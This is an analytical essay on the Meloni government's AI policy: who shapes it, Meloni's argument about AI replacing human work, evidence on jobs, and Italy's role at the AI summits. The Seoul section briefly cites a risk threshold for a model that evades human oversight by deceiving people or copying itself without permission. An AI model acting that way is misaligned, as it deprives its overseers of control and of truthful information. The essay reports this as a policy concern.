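# The Meloni government's AI rhetoric and multilateral AI diplomacy

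## Who makes Italy's AI policy abroad

Artificial intelligence has been a regular subject of Italian diplomacy since 2023. At international meetings the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, warns that AI may replace human intellect and work, and calls for global rules. Ministers, undersecretaries and officials then take this message, or a version of it, into negotiations. Meloni leads Fratelli d'Italia (Brothers of Italy), a party of the nationalist right and the largest in a coalition with Forza Italia and the Lega. The president of the republic appointed her on 21 October 2022, according to a decree of the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2025).

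The Meloni government presents its message on AI through several forums. In the AI summit series, held at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), governments endorse non-binding declarations. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation separate from the European Union, has 46 member states that negotiate human-rights treaties. Its convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. The Mattei Plan, named after Enrico Mattei, the founder of the energy company Eni, is the Meloni government's own programme of partnerships with African states.

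Several offices share the work of representing Italy on AI abroad. Meloni gives the speeches to other leaders. Alessio Butti, undersecretary for technological innovation in the prime minister's office, holds delegated powers over digital policy and draws up the national AI strategy. Adolfo Urso's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy (MIMIT), the industry ministry, attends the AI summits and runs the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with the UN Development Programme and African partner countries. The foreign ministry, under Antonio Tajani, covers the United Nations and bodies such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that now works with the OECD.

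The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs plays a smaller part than one might expect. Its January 2026 web page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the ministry's AI work almost entirely as help for exporters, through Italian participation in events such as Gitex and the Web Summit and through INNOVIT, a San Francisco hub that helps start-ups enter the American market. The page mentions rules for AI in only half a sentence. The content of Italy's position comes from the prime minister's office, mostly from Butti.

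### Butti's powers and where they stop

Butti became an undersecretary, a post below that of minister, on 31 October 2022. Meloni's decree of 25 November 2022, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022), the state's official journal, delegates to him the prime minister's functions in technological innovation and the digital transition. He may set strategic direction, coordinate ministries, propose legislation and check how administrations spend the money for digital programmes. The Department for Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, supports him in this work.

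The 2022 decree names AI once, in a list of emerging technologies that starts with blockchain and also includes augmented reality, the internet of things and quantum technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Meloni signed it. A May 2026 decree from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) describes the same delegation as covering "in particular" the prime minister's functions on artificial intelligence. That is a generous reading of the 2022 text, but not a surprising one given how AI had developed since then.

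Article 2 of the decree allows Butti to represent the Italian government in all international and European forums that set strategic direction on technological innovation, including emerging technologies. He also picks the delegates whom the prime minister's office sends to technical working groups in his field. But he must represent the government *in raccordo* (in liaison) with whichever administrations are competent, and he needs the agreement of Urso's ministry on the spread of technology among private companies. The decree therefore entitles Butti to a seat in any technology forum but doesn't give him the exclusive right to represent Italy there. A MIMIT delegation at an AI summit is compatible with his powers, and the fact that he holds them is not evidence that he attended.

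Two further delegations give Butti more weight at home than his rank suggests. He exercises the prime minister's functions over the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), the technical agency for digital government, and over the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition, where ministers settle digital policy together. Meloni can still take the chair herself. In November 2023 she met ministers and Butti on AI and spoke about the threat to human work. At one session of the interministerial committee that she chaired, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, Urso attended and Tajani joined by video link, along with ministers or undersecretaries for health, justice, the economy, public administration and European affairs. According to the official note, Butti has delegated authority to define the government's strategic guidelines on AI and to coordinate the work.

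He remains in charge of it. La Provincia Pavese's *Butti*, an agency report of 26 November 2026, has him speaking in Rome as undersecretary.

### The committees

The interministerial committee decided on 6 July 2023 to revise the AI programme for 2022–2024, which the Meloni government had inherited. A prime-ministerial decree of 13 October 2023 set up an expert committee to support Butti directly. Decode39 reported that Butti told the news agency Ansa he had signed a decree to appoint its members. The experts wrote the Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026, which came out in July 2024. A technical secretariat at AgID organised their work and helped draft the documents.

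Italy's AI law (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) formalised this practice. The prime minister's digital department drafts the strategy in agreement with two national authorities, AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). The department consults the industry minister on industrial policy, the universities minister on research and training, and the defence minister on systems with both civilian and military uses. The interministerial committee must then approve a strategy at least every two years.

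Butti started the next round on 10 February 2026 with a note to Meloni asking for an update and for names of experts. He wrote to the industry and universities ministries on 16 February and to the defence ministry on 2 April. The defence ministry answered on 5 May. The next day Butti signed, on Meloni's behalf, the decree creating a thirteen-member coordination committee to update the strategy for 2026–2028.

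Gianluigi Greco, a professor, coordinates the committee. The other members include the president of the national research council, several academics, and one nominee each from MIMIT, the universities ministry, the defence ministry and the legal department of the prime minister's office. The committee answers directly to Butti. Its members receive no pay or expenses, and official secrecy covers their proceedings. Their mandate runs to 31 January 2027 at the latest, after which Butti can reactivate the committee on his own initiative.

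None of the thirteen comes from the foreign ministry, and the law's provision on drafting the strategy does not mention the foreign minister. Italian diplomats therefore represent abroad a policy they have no formal role in drafting, at least until the text reaches the interministerial committee, whose meetings Tajani has attended. That may matter little while the strategy deals with skills, computing power and public services. It would matter more if Italy wanted to turn Meloni's call for global rules into a detailed negotiating position, since its diplomats would have to negotiate it.

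Only the committee of thirteen experts under Greco writes the strategy, but its name is easy to confuse with others because Italian AI law has more than one "coordination committee". A draft decree of June 2026, available from Certifico, uses the term for a separate body in the prime minister's office that links the national authorities. The record of a September 2025 debate in the Senato della Repubblica (2025), the upper house, describes another, which steers the public bodies and foundations that work on digital innovation and AI.

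### What Butti thinks

Butti's tone is more optimistic than Meloni's. In a video message to a 2025 student technology event, reported in the Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Technology must remain human*, he called himself an "incurable optimist" and predicted that the technological future "will remain a fully human future". He made this conditional on governments keeping technology within legal and ethical limits that protect the human presence without stifling innovation. He described this as a continuous balancing act involving the European regulation, the Italian bill (then still before parliament), international negotiations, and talks with companies and researchers.

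Butti defended the EU's AI Act, which sets common European rules for AI systems, by telling a 2024 conference that when nobody quite knows how a technology will develop, a government should begin by setting some constraints. Alfieri's *Butti* also reports him conceding the common complaint that Europe is "the world champion in regulating" but less energetic when it has to invest and, above all, finish projects. He pointed to €1 billion of Italian public money for start-ups and for finding a national champion, but said this was clearly not enough without private capital. OlbiaNotizie's *Innovazione, Butti* (2026) reports that he told a managers' forum in July 2026 that Italian adoption of AI had increased sharply, but that companies were having a harder time than their American and Chinese rivals.

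In autumn 2026 he gave two speeches within five weeks that differed in emphasis. Another agency report, OlbiaNotizie's *Innovazione, Butti* (2026), reports that in Naples on 24 October he insisted that AI and quantum computing need rules, laws and sanctions, with human dignity at the centre. In Rome on 26 November he said that rules risk going out of date before anyone approves them, and described the government's approach as "fewer rules, more vision". The two views are compatible if the aim is a short list of rules with penalties attached, and the legislation suggests that it is. In the implementing decrees that the cabinet examined on 10 June (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026), the government used an option in the AI Act to set maximum fines below the European ceilings. Still, a foreign counterpart who had heard only the Naples speech would have expected stricter regulation from Italy than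 one who had heard only the Rome speech.

### One position from draft to podium

The reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct is the best-documented case of an Italian position passing from one office to another. The G7 agreed the code, a set of voluntary commitments for organisations that develop advanced AI, under Japan's presidency in 2023. A voluntary code has little effect unless others can see who is following it. Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024, and at a ministerial meeting in Trento that March, where Butti chaired the digital sessions, it undertook to develop ways of monitoring the code's adoption.

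Butti's department coordinated the G7 working group on digital matters. According to the Italian Department for Digital Transformation's *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting in Cernobbio* (2024), the Italian presidency drafted a reporting framework. It then ran a pilot with twenty organisations in ten countries from 19 July to 6 September, with the OECD's support. On 1 October the department still expected to need some months to finalise the text.

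In late 2024, Maria Tripodi, an undersecretary at the foreign ministry, spoke in place of Tajani at the GPAI summit in Belgrade. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Undersecretary Tripodi attends the Global Partnership summit on Artificial Intelligence* reports that she listed the "monitoring mechanism of the Hiroshima Code of Conduct" among the results of Italy's G7 presidency. She also recalled Meloni's appeal, at the G7 leaders' summit in Borgo Egnazia, for an international order based on rules and values.

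Butti's department produced the technical content, the OECD helped test it, Tripodi, a junior foreign minister, presented it, and Meloni framed it politically. The two official accounts do not cover the handover between the department and the foreign ministry, so it is hard to tell whether the ministry shaped the position or simply announced it. Tripodi's announcement was also narrower than the rhetoric around it, because a reporting scheme for a voluntary code makes companies' conduct easier to inspect but leaves them free to stay out.

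### Overlaps, and the argument about them

Divided responsibility has produced some rivalry. Razzante (2024), in the November opinion piece *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, described Butti and Urso as competing for powers over different parts of the internet, "not without friction". Razzante attributed this to party strategy: Fratelli d'Italia wanted AI for itself, while Forza Italia guarded television and the press through Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing. This is one commentator's reading, and Razzante documents no particular quarrel. But the 2022 decree leaves room for one, because it requires Butti to seek MIMIT's agreement and has no provision for what happens if he fails to get it.

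Some of the same people also hold several roles. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Gregorian University and advises Pope Leo XIV, sits on Butti's strategy committee and heads a separate commission on AI and information under Barachini. Butti led an Italian delegation to New York, North Carolina's Research Triangle and Washington in September 2026. According to il Giornale's *Dal quantum al 6G, la missione di Butti negli Stati Uniti* (2026), the trip aimed to turn the technological alliance with the United States into investment and business opportunities. The foreign ministry describes its own innovation diplomacy in very similar terms. The June 2026 draft decrees would make ACN the single point of contact with EU institutions on the AI Act, adding another Italian body that deals with Brussels.

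The sharpest public criticism came from Mannino (2026), in *Ecco la strategia IA del governo Meloni*, an article in the online magazine InsideOver about the new strategy committee. Mannino complained that too many bodies share the same job and that all of them answer to the government of the day. He preferred a single independent authority that each new government could not restaff, and noted that the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, a network of digital-rights groups that includes Amnesty International Italy, had hinted at the same idea a year earlier. He attributed the number of bodies to patronage, since more institutions mean more posts to hand out. This explanation is weak for the strategy committee, whose members are unpaid, and Mannino himself notes that Benanti's other commission is unpaid too.

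Lawyers and legislators raised concerns about coordination before Mannino did. While the AI bill was in parliament, a committee opinion in the Italian Senate's papers suggested specifying how the planned coordination committee would function and cooperate with other administrations and independent authorities. *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, a legal commentary on the finished law, lists fragile coordination between the authorities among the risks already apparent.

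The government had made its own case five days before Mannino's article, in a statement of 10 June from the Consiglio dei Ministri (cabinet), which argued that AI governance should be clear, cooperative and proportionate. AgID handles notification under the AI Act, and ACN supervises the market. The financial regulators and the data protection authority remain responsible for their own fields. The authorities share information and report every year to the prime minister's office through a coordination committee. The government says this arrangement serves a human-centred approach, in which AI may support decisions but may not replace human responsibility.

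This is a fair answer to the criticism that responsibilities are muddled, since each body has a stated task, but it does little to address concerns about independence. The department that drafts the national strategy works for Butti. He also exercises the prime minister's delegated functions over AgID, one of the two authorities that must agree to the draft, and over the interministerial committee that gives final approval. Other ministers can object in the committee, and ACN, the other authority, must also agree to the draft, but the strategy never needs the consent of a body outside the government's control.

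## Meloni's argument about AI and human work

Meloni argued for global AI rules at the UN General Assembly on 20 September 2023, and she has repeated parts of that argument ever since, some almost word for word. The AI passage is just over 200 words long in the official English translation, *Prime Minister Meloni's speech at the 78th United Nations General Assembly* (2023).

### The argument of September 2023

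Meloni argued that technology now develops faster than governments can manage its effects, and that progress, which used to improve human capacities, now risks replacing them. In her account, earlier machines took over physical tasks and left people free for intellectual and organisational work, whereas AI threatens the intellect itself. She expected the job market to suffer most, and warned that "more and more people will no longer be necessary" in a world where a few hold power and wealth. She therefore argued that governments should not treat AI as a "free zone without rules" and that they need "global governance mechanisms" to keep it within ethical boundaries. She also called on them to put into practice algorethics, which she defined as ethics for algorithms.

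Meloni's argument is weakest where it moves from AI threatening human intellect to people becoming unnecessary. Workers who lost physical jobs to machines could move into mental work, and she assumes that workers who lose mental jobs to AI will have nowhere comparable to go. She also oversimplifies the history. Calculating machines, automatic switchboards and office computers took over work from clerks, telephone operators and typists, much of it mental, and other office jobs replaced it. For her conclusion to follow, AI would have to do most mental work more cheaply than people, including the new tasks that appear as old ones vanish. That may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that AI can do intellectual tasks, and Meloni gave no separate argument for it.

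The passage on AI comes late in a speech mostly about war, migration and Africa. Meloni opened with what she called the two premises of the UN, which were the nation, which answers a human need to belong, and reason, which lets nations settle disputes without force. She attacked people-smugglers for trading in human life. She also criticised foreign powers for exploiting Africa, which she described as rich in resources, and promised that the Mattei Plan would offer cooperation between equals. She raised AI just after listing threats to the "sacredness of the human being", among them invasion, poverty, concentrated wealth and a returning slave trade. In her argument, human dignity is violated both by traffickers who treat people as goods and by machines that make people superfluous. Meloni closed by citing Pope John Paul II, who told the Assembly in 1979 that political activity comes from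 human beings and exists for them.

This setting helps explain why Meloni, a nationalist who calls a world without borders utopian and self-serving, would ask for global governance. Nations remain the parties to any agreement and reach it by reason. But an agreement among sovereign states binds only those that join, and the countries with the largest AI companies would give up the most by joining. Meloni did not say how she would persuade them.

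### Algorethics and the Rome Call

The word "algorethics" came to the UN from Benanti, the friar on Butti's strategy committee. He coined it in 2018 in a book that contrasted it with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, according to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Algorethics at the UN* (2023). Pope Francis first used it in November 2019, at a congress on the dignity of children in the digital world. He used it again on 28 February 2020, in a speech to the Pontifical Academy for Life that Vincenzo Paglia read for him. The same day, Microsoft, IBM and Italy's innovation minister at the time were among the first to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed pledge.

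In November 2023 Meloni cited the Rome Call as a starting point and thanked Benanti, its co-author, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*. The Rome Call also contrasts technology that supports people with technology that gradually replaces them, which is close to her own contrast between optimising and replacing. It is harder to say whether she took this contrast from Benanti too, because the fear of replacement is much older than the Rome Call.

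Signatories of the Rome Call accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Most concern how people design and run a system. Only inclusion, the idea that everyone should benefit, concerns who gains from it. A company could build accounting software that is transparent, impartial and secure, and still use it to replace its accountants. Algorethics therefore addresses Meloni's worry about who controls the machines much better than her worry about job losses.

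The Church has kept up the pressure under Francis's successor, Leo XIV. Santucci (2026), in *L'IA arriva al G7*, reported that before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that June, bishops' conferences appealed to them to govern AI properly.

### How the argument changed

In November 2023, Meloni told her ministers that AI gives whoever controls it a competitive advantage, as energy does, and warned that the gap between leaders and laggards could cause tension, "if not outright conflict". She also expected AI to affect democracy, because voters would struggle to tell real material from fake and outsiders could interfere. She compared AI with globalisation, which in her view had concentrated wealth at the top and impoverished the middle class.

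The comparison with globalisation means Meloni does not have to show that AI will cause mass unemployment. Globalisation left most people in rich countries in work but shifted income and bargaining power away from some of them, and AI could do the same. The fear that the middle class will shrink because its members earn less is more plausible than the fear that nobody will need them, but Meloni has continued to express both.

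*President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'* (2024), recorded for a conference of Butti's department that March, repeats the warning about the intellect. This time she described intellect as what had always prevented machines from replacing people. She did not mention concentrated wealth or unnecessary workers, and spoke of an "Italian way" to develop and govern AI, backed by €1 billion of investment. She was therefore already speaking of the Italian way two and a half years before it became her main theme in autumn 2026.

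Meloni gave two speeches at the UN during the 79th General Assembly (UNGA79) in September 2024. At the Summit of the Future, a meeting on reforming international cooperation, she called AI "a great multiplier" and asked what people wanted to multiply. She said it could help cure diseases or further upset global balances, and that only political decisions could determine which. In the general debate, she returned to the risks of AI replacing workers and concentrating wealth, but doubted that AI deserved to be called intelligence, since "intelligence is about asking questions, not answering them through data processing".

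These ideas are harder to reconcile than they first appear, because a multiplier increases what people do, while a replacement does it for them. It is also unclear how AI could supplant the intellect if it only processes data. Meloni could reply that an employer pays for a translation or a diagnosis and doesn't much care whether the system that produced it understands anything. With that reply, her economic argument holds, but the question of what counts as intelligence becomes irrelevant to it.

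Other members of the government were less anxious. In his *UNGA79* statement at another UN event that month, Valentino Valentini, the deputy minister at MIMIT, said that "what we have to overcome is fear".

A year later, Meloni did not repeat the warning in her UN speech of 24 September 2025. According to the text printed in Decode39's *At UNGA, Meloni stresses Italy's Transatlantic bridge role*, she mentioned AI only as a field in which Italy would work with African start-ups. She still spoke of a middle class under pressure and of globalisation's broken promises, but this time she blamed European environmental policy.

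Meloni did not attend the General Assembly in 2026. Sky TG24's *Meloni si chiude in casa* (2026) described this as the first time in fifteen years that an Italian prime minister had skipped it, and attributed her absence to domestic campaigning. Tajani spoke for Italy instead. According to Italian Network's *ITALIANI.ITALIANI ALL'ESTERO* (2026), he listed competition over AI with trade wars and hybrid attacks as fronts of "a single great transformation", and called for a new framework of rules to govern change. His remarks were closer to Meloni's 2023 point about rivalry between states than to her point about work.

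Work remained central when she spoke to Italians. In a message to a 2026 conference on AI and work, summarised by 9Colonne, she warned of obsolete workers and a shrinking middle class. In July she told the congress of Uil, one of Italy's main trade unions, that the risk of "millions of people" being pushed out of the labour market was very real. She also said there that work is a source of dignity and identity as well as income. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* also reports a new concern about AI agents, which plan and act with growing autonomy and keep working after the user stops giving instructions.

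Meloni's latest long statement of this view is her June speech to the G7 at Evian, which La Stampa published on 14 September (Spadaro, *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia*, 2026). She named jobs, the liability of autonomous agents and digital identity as the three areas of concern (Secolo d'Italia, *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech*, 2026). She also proposed global standards in the name of a "technological humanism" (Euronews, *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI*, 2026).

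By then her tone at home was becoming more hopeful. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that on 9 September she told television viewers that Italy faced a choice between innovation that serves people and innovation that ends up conditioning them, and that her government had chosen the first. On 12 October she told Assolombarda, the Milan employers' association, that Italy should bring AI into what it already does best. Zazoom's *Meloni* (2026) quotes her describing an AI that grows out of manufacturing and "works with people and not in their place". Five days later she repeated the phrase to a business forum near Bologna. She added that small and medium-sized firms must come first and that Italians "must not be afraid" of the opportunity, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

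Meloni still believes that people must stay at the centre and that politics has to ensure it, but her view of replacement has changed. In 2023 she presented it as the direction in which the technology was moving, while in October 2026 she presented it as something Italy could avoid by building the right kind of AI. Her audiences explain part of the difference, since employers and trade unionists want to hear different things, and she had warned the unionists only three months earlier. Her more hopeful argument depends on finding a way to steer companies towards tools that assist workers, because manufacturers that can save money by replacing people have an incentive to do so.

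### The evidence on jobs

Her warning combines three claims that need separate tests: that AI can do a worker's tasks, that employers will replace the worker with it, and that the worker will not find other work.

Italy's best data on AI and work cover adoption. *Imprese e ICT* (2025), an annual survey of firms with at least ten employees by Istat, the national statistics office, found that 16.4% used at least one AI technology, up from 8.2% the year before. More than half of firms with 250 or more employees did so, against about one in six smaller firms. Since more than four in five firms did not use AI, it could hardly have replaced most Italian office workers by 2025, though adoption was growing fast and the survey does not measure effects on jobs. The figures do suggest that Meloni is right to worry about small firms, which risk falling behind larger competitors well before they replace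 many of their own staff.

Italy has created a body that could fill the gap. The AI law gave the labour ministry an Observatory on the adoption of AI at work, whose tasks include monitoring. The Observatory held a working session on a national strategy in November 2026, according to Italpress' *IA e lavoro, l'Osservatorio verso una Strategia nazionale* (2026). A month later its steering committee approved updated guidelines and a strategy for 2027–2029, according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026).

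Evidence on what AI does to workers has to come from outside Italy. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. The assistant took over some of the agents' tasks without replacing the agents, and it narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger staff. But a firm whose agents work faster can either answer more calls or employ fewer agents.

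Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. The workers were in eleven occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and were surveyed in late 2023 and 2024. The paper compared changes in earnings and hours according to whether workers had adopted chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. It found no significant effect in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1%, which counts heavily against the idea that chatbots had already made large numbers of people unnecessary. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but little of this gain showed up in their pay, which gives some support to Meloni's argument about distribution.

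The evidence most favourable to her comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work, and was absent where it mostly assists workers. The study is observational, so part of the decline could have other causes, such as a correction after the pandemic hiring boom.

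The Danish and American findings are compatible. Employers can stop hiring juniors long before they dismiss existing staff or cut their pay, and a study of people already in work will largely miss this. If this is happening, people trying to enter a profession are the first to lose out. In her speeches, Meloni says much more about workers whom AI makes obsolete than about these newcomers, and retraining does little for someone who has not yet had a first job.

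This evidence does not settle her forecast, because the Danish data end in 2024 and the American data in mid-2025, before the spread of the agents she described to Uil. Both studies weaken her argument when she speaks as if mass replacement were already under way, but neither shows how many tasks agents will take over, or how fast. Her premise that AI threatens intellectual work has held up well, but her conclusion about people nobody needs remains a prediction, and the evidence so far fits the globalisation comparison better.

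### What the global rules would contain

At the UN in 2023 Meloni named no institution, obligation or penalty. In 2024 she said that global governance should balance innovation, rights, labour, intellectual property, freedom of expression and democracy, without indicating which should give way when they conflict. Her calls for governance have remained this general. At Assolombarda she called governance urgent but said that it had to be global, and that Italy looked "with interest" at all initiatives in that direction. This wording suggests a government ready to support other people's proposals.

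In 2025, Italy's Mission to the UN called the Global Digital Compact the first truly global framework for the ethical development of AI. Governments adopted the compact at the Summit of the Future, but it is not binding. It led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can give orders to a company. Meloni told the summit that multilateralism should not be a club that writes "useless documents crammed with good intentions". The compact will need a good deal of supporting national legislation to meet that standard.

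Her most concrete contribution is the question of liability. She asked Uil's members who is at fault if an agent causes harm while pursuing a goal, and whether it is the person who gave the first command, the platform or the programmer. She said that nobody could answer, and that a state under the rule of law cannot accept power without responsibility. She had already put the question to the heads of the main AI companies and to other G7 leaders, and intended to do so again. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, because the EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect. But an agent may do damage without any defect that a victim could prove, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Common rules on this point would be useful, and lawyers could draft them.

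Liability rules would not keep anyone in work, however, because they decide who pays for damage, and a lawful redundancy is not damage in that sense. Governments that want to spread the gains from AI more widely have to use taxes, competition law, wage bargaining or public ownership, and Meloni has proposed no international version of any of these. In her 2026 message on AI and work, she lists national measures: training, better jobs, and rules on transparency, privacy and discrimination. She also mentions an action plan on AI and labour from Italy's G7 presidency. At the Uil congress, she said "we must ask ourselves" about the distribution of wealth.

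Her defenders can fairly say that the first task is to keep the economy able to adapt. Walter Rizzetto, a Fratelli d'Italia member who chairs the labour committee of the lower house, argued in November 2026 for a middle course between those who expect drastic job losses and those who expect liberation from manual work. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro* reports that he wants to put training and retraining first, with legal limits on what digital giants may do in fields such as health and defence. There is also a good case for making such limits international, because a country that restricts AI alone may lose business to those that do not. Meloni's account of the race for advantage explains why each government would hesitate to move first. That reasoning applies to rules on companies and taxes on their profits, but Italy can pay for training, unemployment insurance and help for young people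 looking for a first job without waiting for other countries.

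## The summit declarations and the Council of Europe treaty

Italy has endorsed the main, non-binding declaration of each of the four AI summits. It has not signed the Council of Europe AI convention, because the European Union decided to join without its member states. Italy voted for that step in July 2025 but put on record that it disagreed with the legal reasoning.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

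Urso represented Italy on the first day. Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)* listed him for sessions on the misuse of AI models and on what policymakers could do about it. According to Business24, he told the summit that governments needed binding rules on complex systems, with advance risk analysis and clear responsibilities for everyone involved. He said some systems had already shown abilities that their developers did not expect. He also wanted global governance of the sector to keep innovation from concentrating too much power in a few private organisations.

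Governments agreed to something much softer that day. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including Italy, the United States and China. They accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together, develop policies in proportion to them and support an international network of safety research. Each government could adapt this to its own circumstances and laws, and the declaration has no deadlines, budget or penalties. Others besides Urso wanted more. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) notes that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing eventually, but the participants left that for later summits.

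Meloni attended the summit on 2 November, according to the Italian Government's *President Meloni attends AI Safety Summit* (2023). Decode39 described her as the only EU prime minister there. France and Germany sent their economy ministers, who stand beside her in the group photograph in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023).

She repeated her warning about jobs. Il Globo also quotes her on dangers she had left out of her UN speech six weeks earlier. They include opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life, and criminals who use language models to make weapons, cause biological harm, attack computer networks or write personalised phishing messages. These concerns were closer to the summit's agenda, since the declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. She also announced a conference on AI and work for Italy's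 G7 year.

Italy joined a second, smaller agreement that day. Ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies backed a plan for testing new models, set out in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public testing and to share the results where they could do so safely. They also recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries. Italy had very little to do on this last point because none of the ten companies was Italian.

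### Seoul, May 2024

Meloni addressed the Seoul leaders' session by video, as all the leaders met remotely. Much of *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (Italian Government, 2024) restates her argument about AI and human work. The newer material concerns the roles of governments and companies. She again asked for global governance mechanisms, but this time "while respecting the various approaches implemented in single national realities". She placed much of the burden on companies, which she said had to focus on managing risk, accountability and transparency, and she proposed an alliance between governments and business to keep AI under human control.

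The qualification about national approaches matters because governments that keep their own approaches can agree on common tests or accident reporting, but are unlikely to produce a single set of rules. Meloni was describing coordination, which is roughly what the summits offered.

She also credited Bletchley with "the definition of agreed safety tests for enterprises". This overstated the result, since the participants had agreed to work towards shared methods and, eventually, shared standards, but had not defined any tests.

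Italy endorsed three texts in two days. The first, on 21 May, was the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), a leaders' declaration which Italy agreed with nine other countries and the EU. The leaders backed the Hiroshima code of conduct, which Italy was then working on as G7 president. They also supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain had announced the first such institute at Bletchley.

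An annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covers cooperation among such institutes. The same eleven signatories intended to make their testing methods compatible and share information about models, including their capabilities and risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) describes the outcome as an agreement to establish an international network of institutes. The leaders more cautiously expressed a "shared ambition" to develop one.

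The third text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the most specific summit text that Italy has endorsed. Ministers from 27 countries, including Italy, and an EU representative agreed to it on 22 May. It does not name any of the ministers, including Italy's. The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Their two examples were a model that gives meaningful help to people making chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

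### Italy and the safety institutes

Italy has done little to build the kind of institution the Seoul texts depend on. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany were the only two of the Seoul declaration's eleven signatories that were not members themselves, and the EU represented both.

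Italy's 2025 AI law did not create a safety institute either. AgID's and ACN's work under the AI Act overlaps only partly with a safety institute's, because a market supervisor checks whether products comply with the law, whereas an institute tests the most powerful models for unintended abilities.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this to Brussels, because the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the largest general-purpose models, and specialists who can test them are scarce. The drawback is that Italy has few findings of its own to share when governments compare results, and must rely on others' tests when it argues about what the rules should contain.

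### Paris, February 2025

Meloni did not attend the Paris AI summit. La Voce di New York's *Guterres e Vance al vertice AI di Parigi* (2025) reports that Urso attended, while she spoke about AI in Rome at the national assembly of Cisl, a trade union confederation. There she repeated her warning about work and proposed a very large retraining programme.

Urso told the summit that Europe should follow its own human-centred path, in line with the "third way" between the United States and China that French president Emmanuel Macron had spoken of. Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025) reports that he added that rules were not enough and that Europe also needed tools to unlock investment. At Bletchley he had put binding rules first. The change of emphasis matched the mood in Paris, where Macron promised to cut red tape.

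The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes Italy, 57 other states, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or Britain. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that too much regulation could strangle the AI industry. The British government said it could not agree with every part of the text, according to La Voce di New York.

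Italy's signature thus put it on the other side from Washington, but its significance is limited. The whole EU endorsed the statement, and Italy would have had to break with 26 partners to stay out. The statement also commits governments to less on safety than the Seoul texts did. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies made there, but they included none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose.

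On 6 February EU governments voted unanimously to let the Commission endorse the statement for the Union, but Italy attached one reservation, about a planned Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator meant to support open and non-commercial AI. In a declaration included in the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), published the next day, Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join the project because there were not yet "enough details about it available". The French presidency's release, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), names nine founding members, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, but not Italy.

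The Paris statement is closer to Meloni's economic argument than any other summit text. Its signatories wanted to avoid market concentration and backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. Italy's own labour observatory, created by the AI law seven months later, would fit into such a network. But observatories only collect evidence, and the governments did not say what they would do if it showed that AI was harming jobs.

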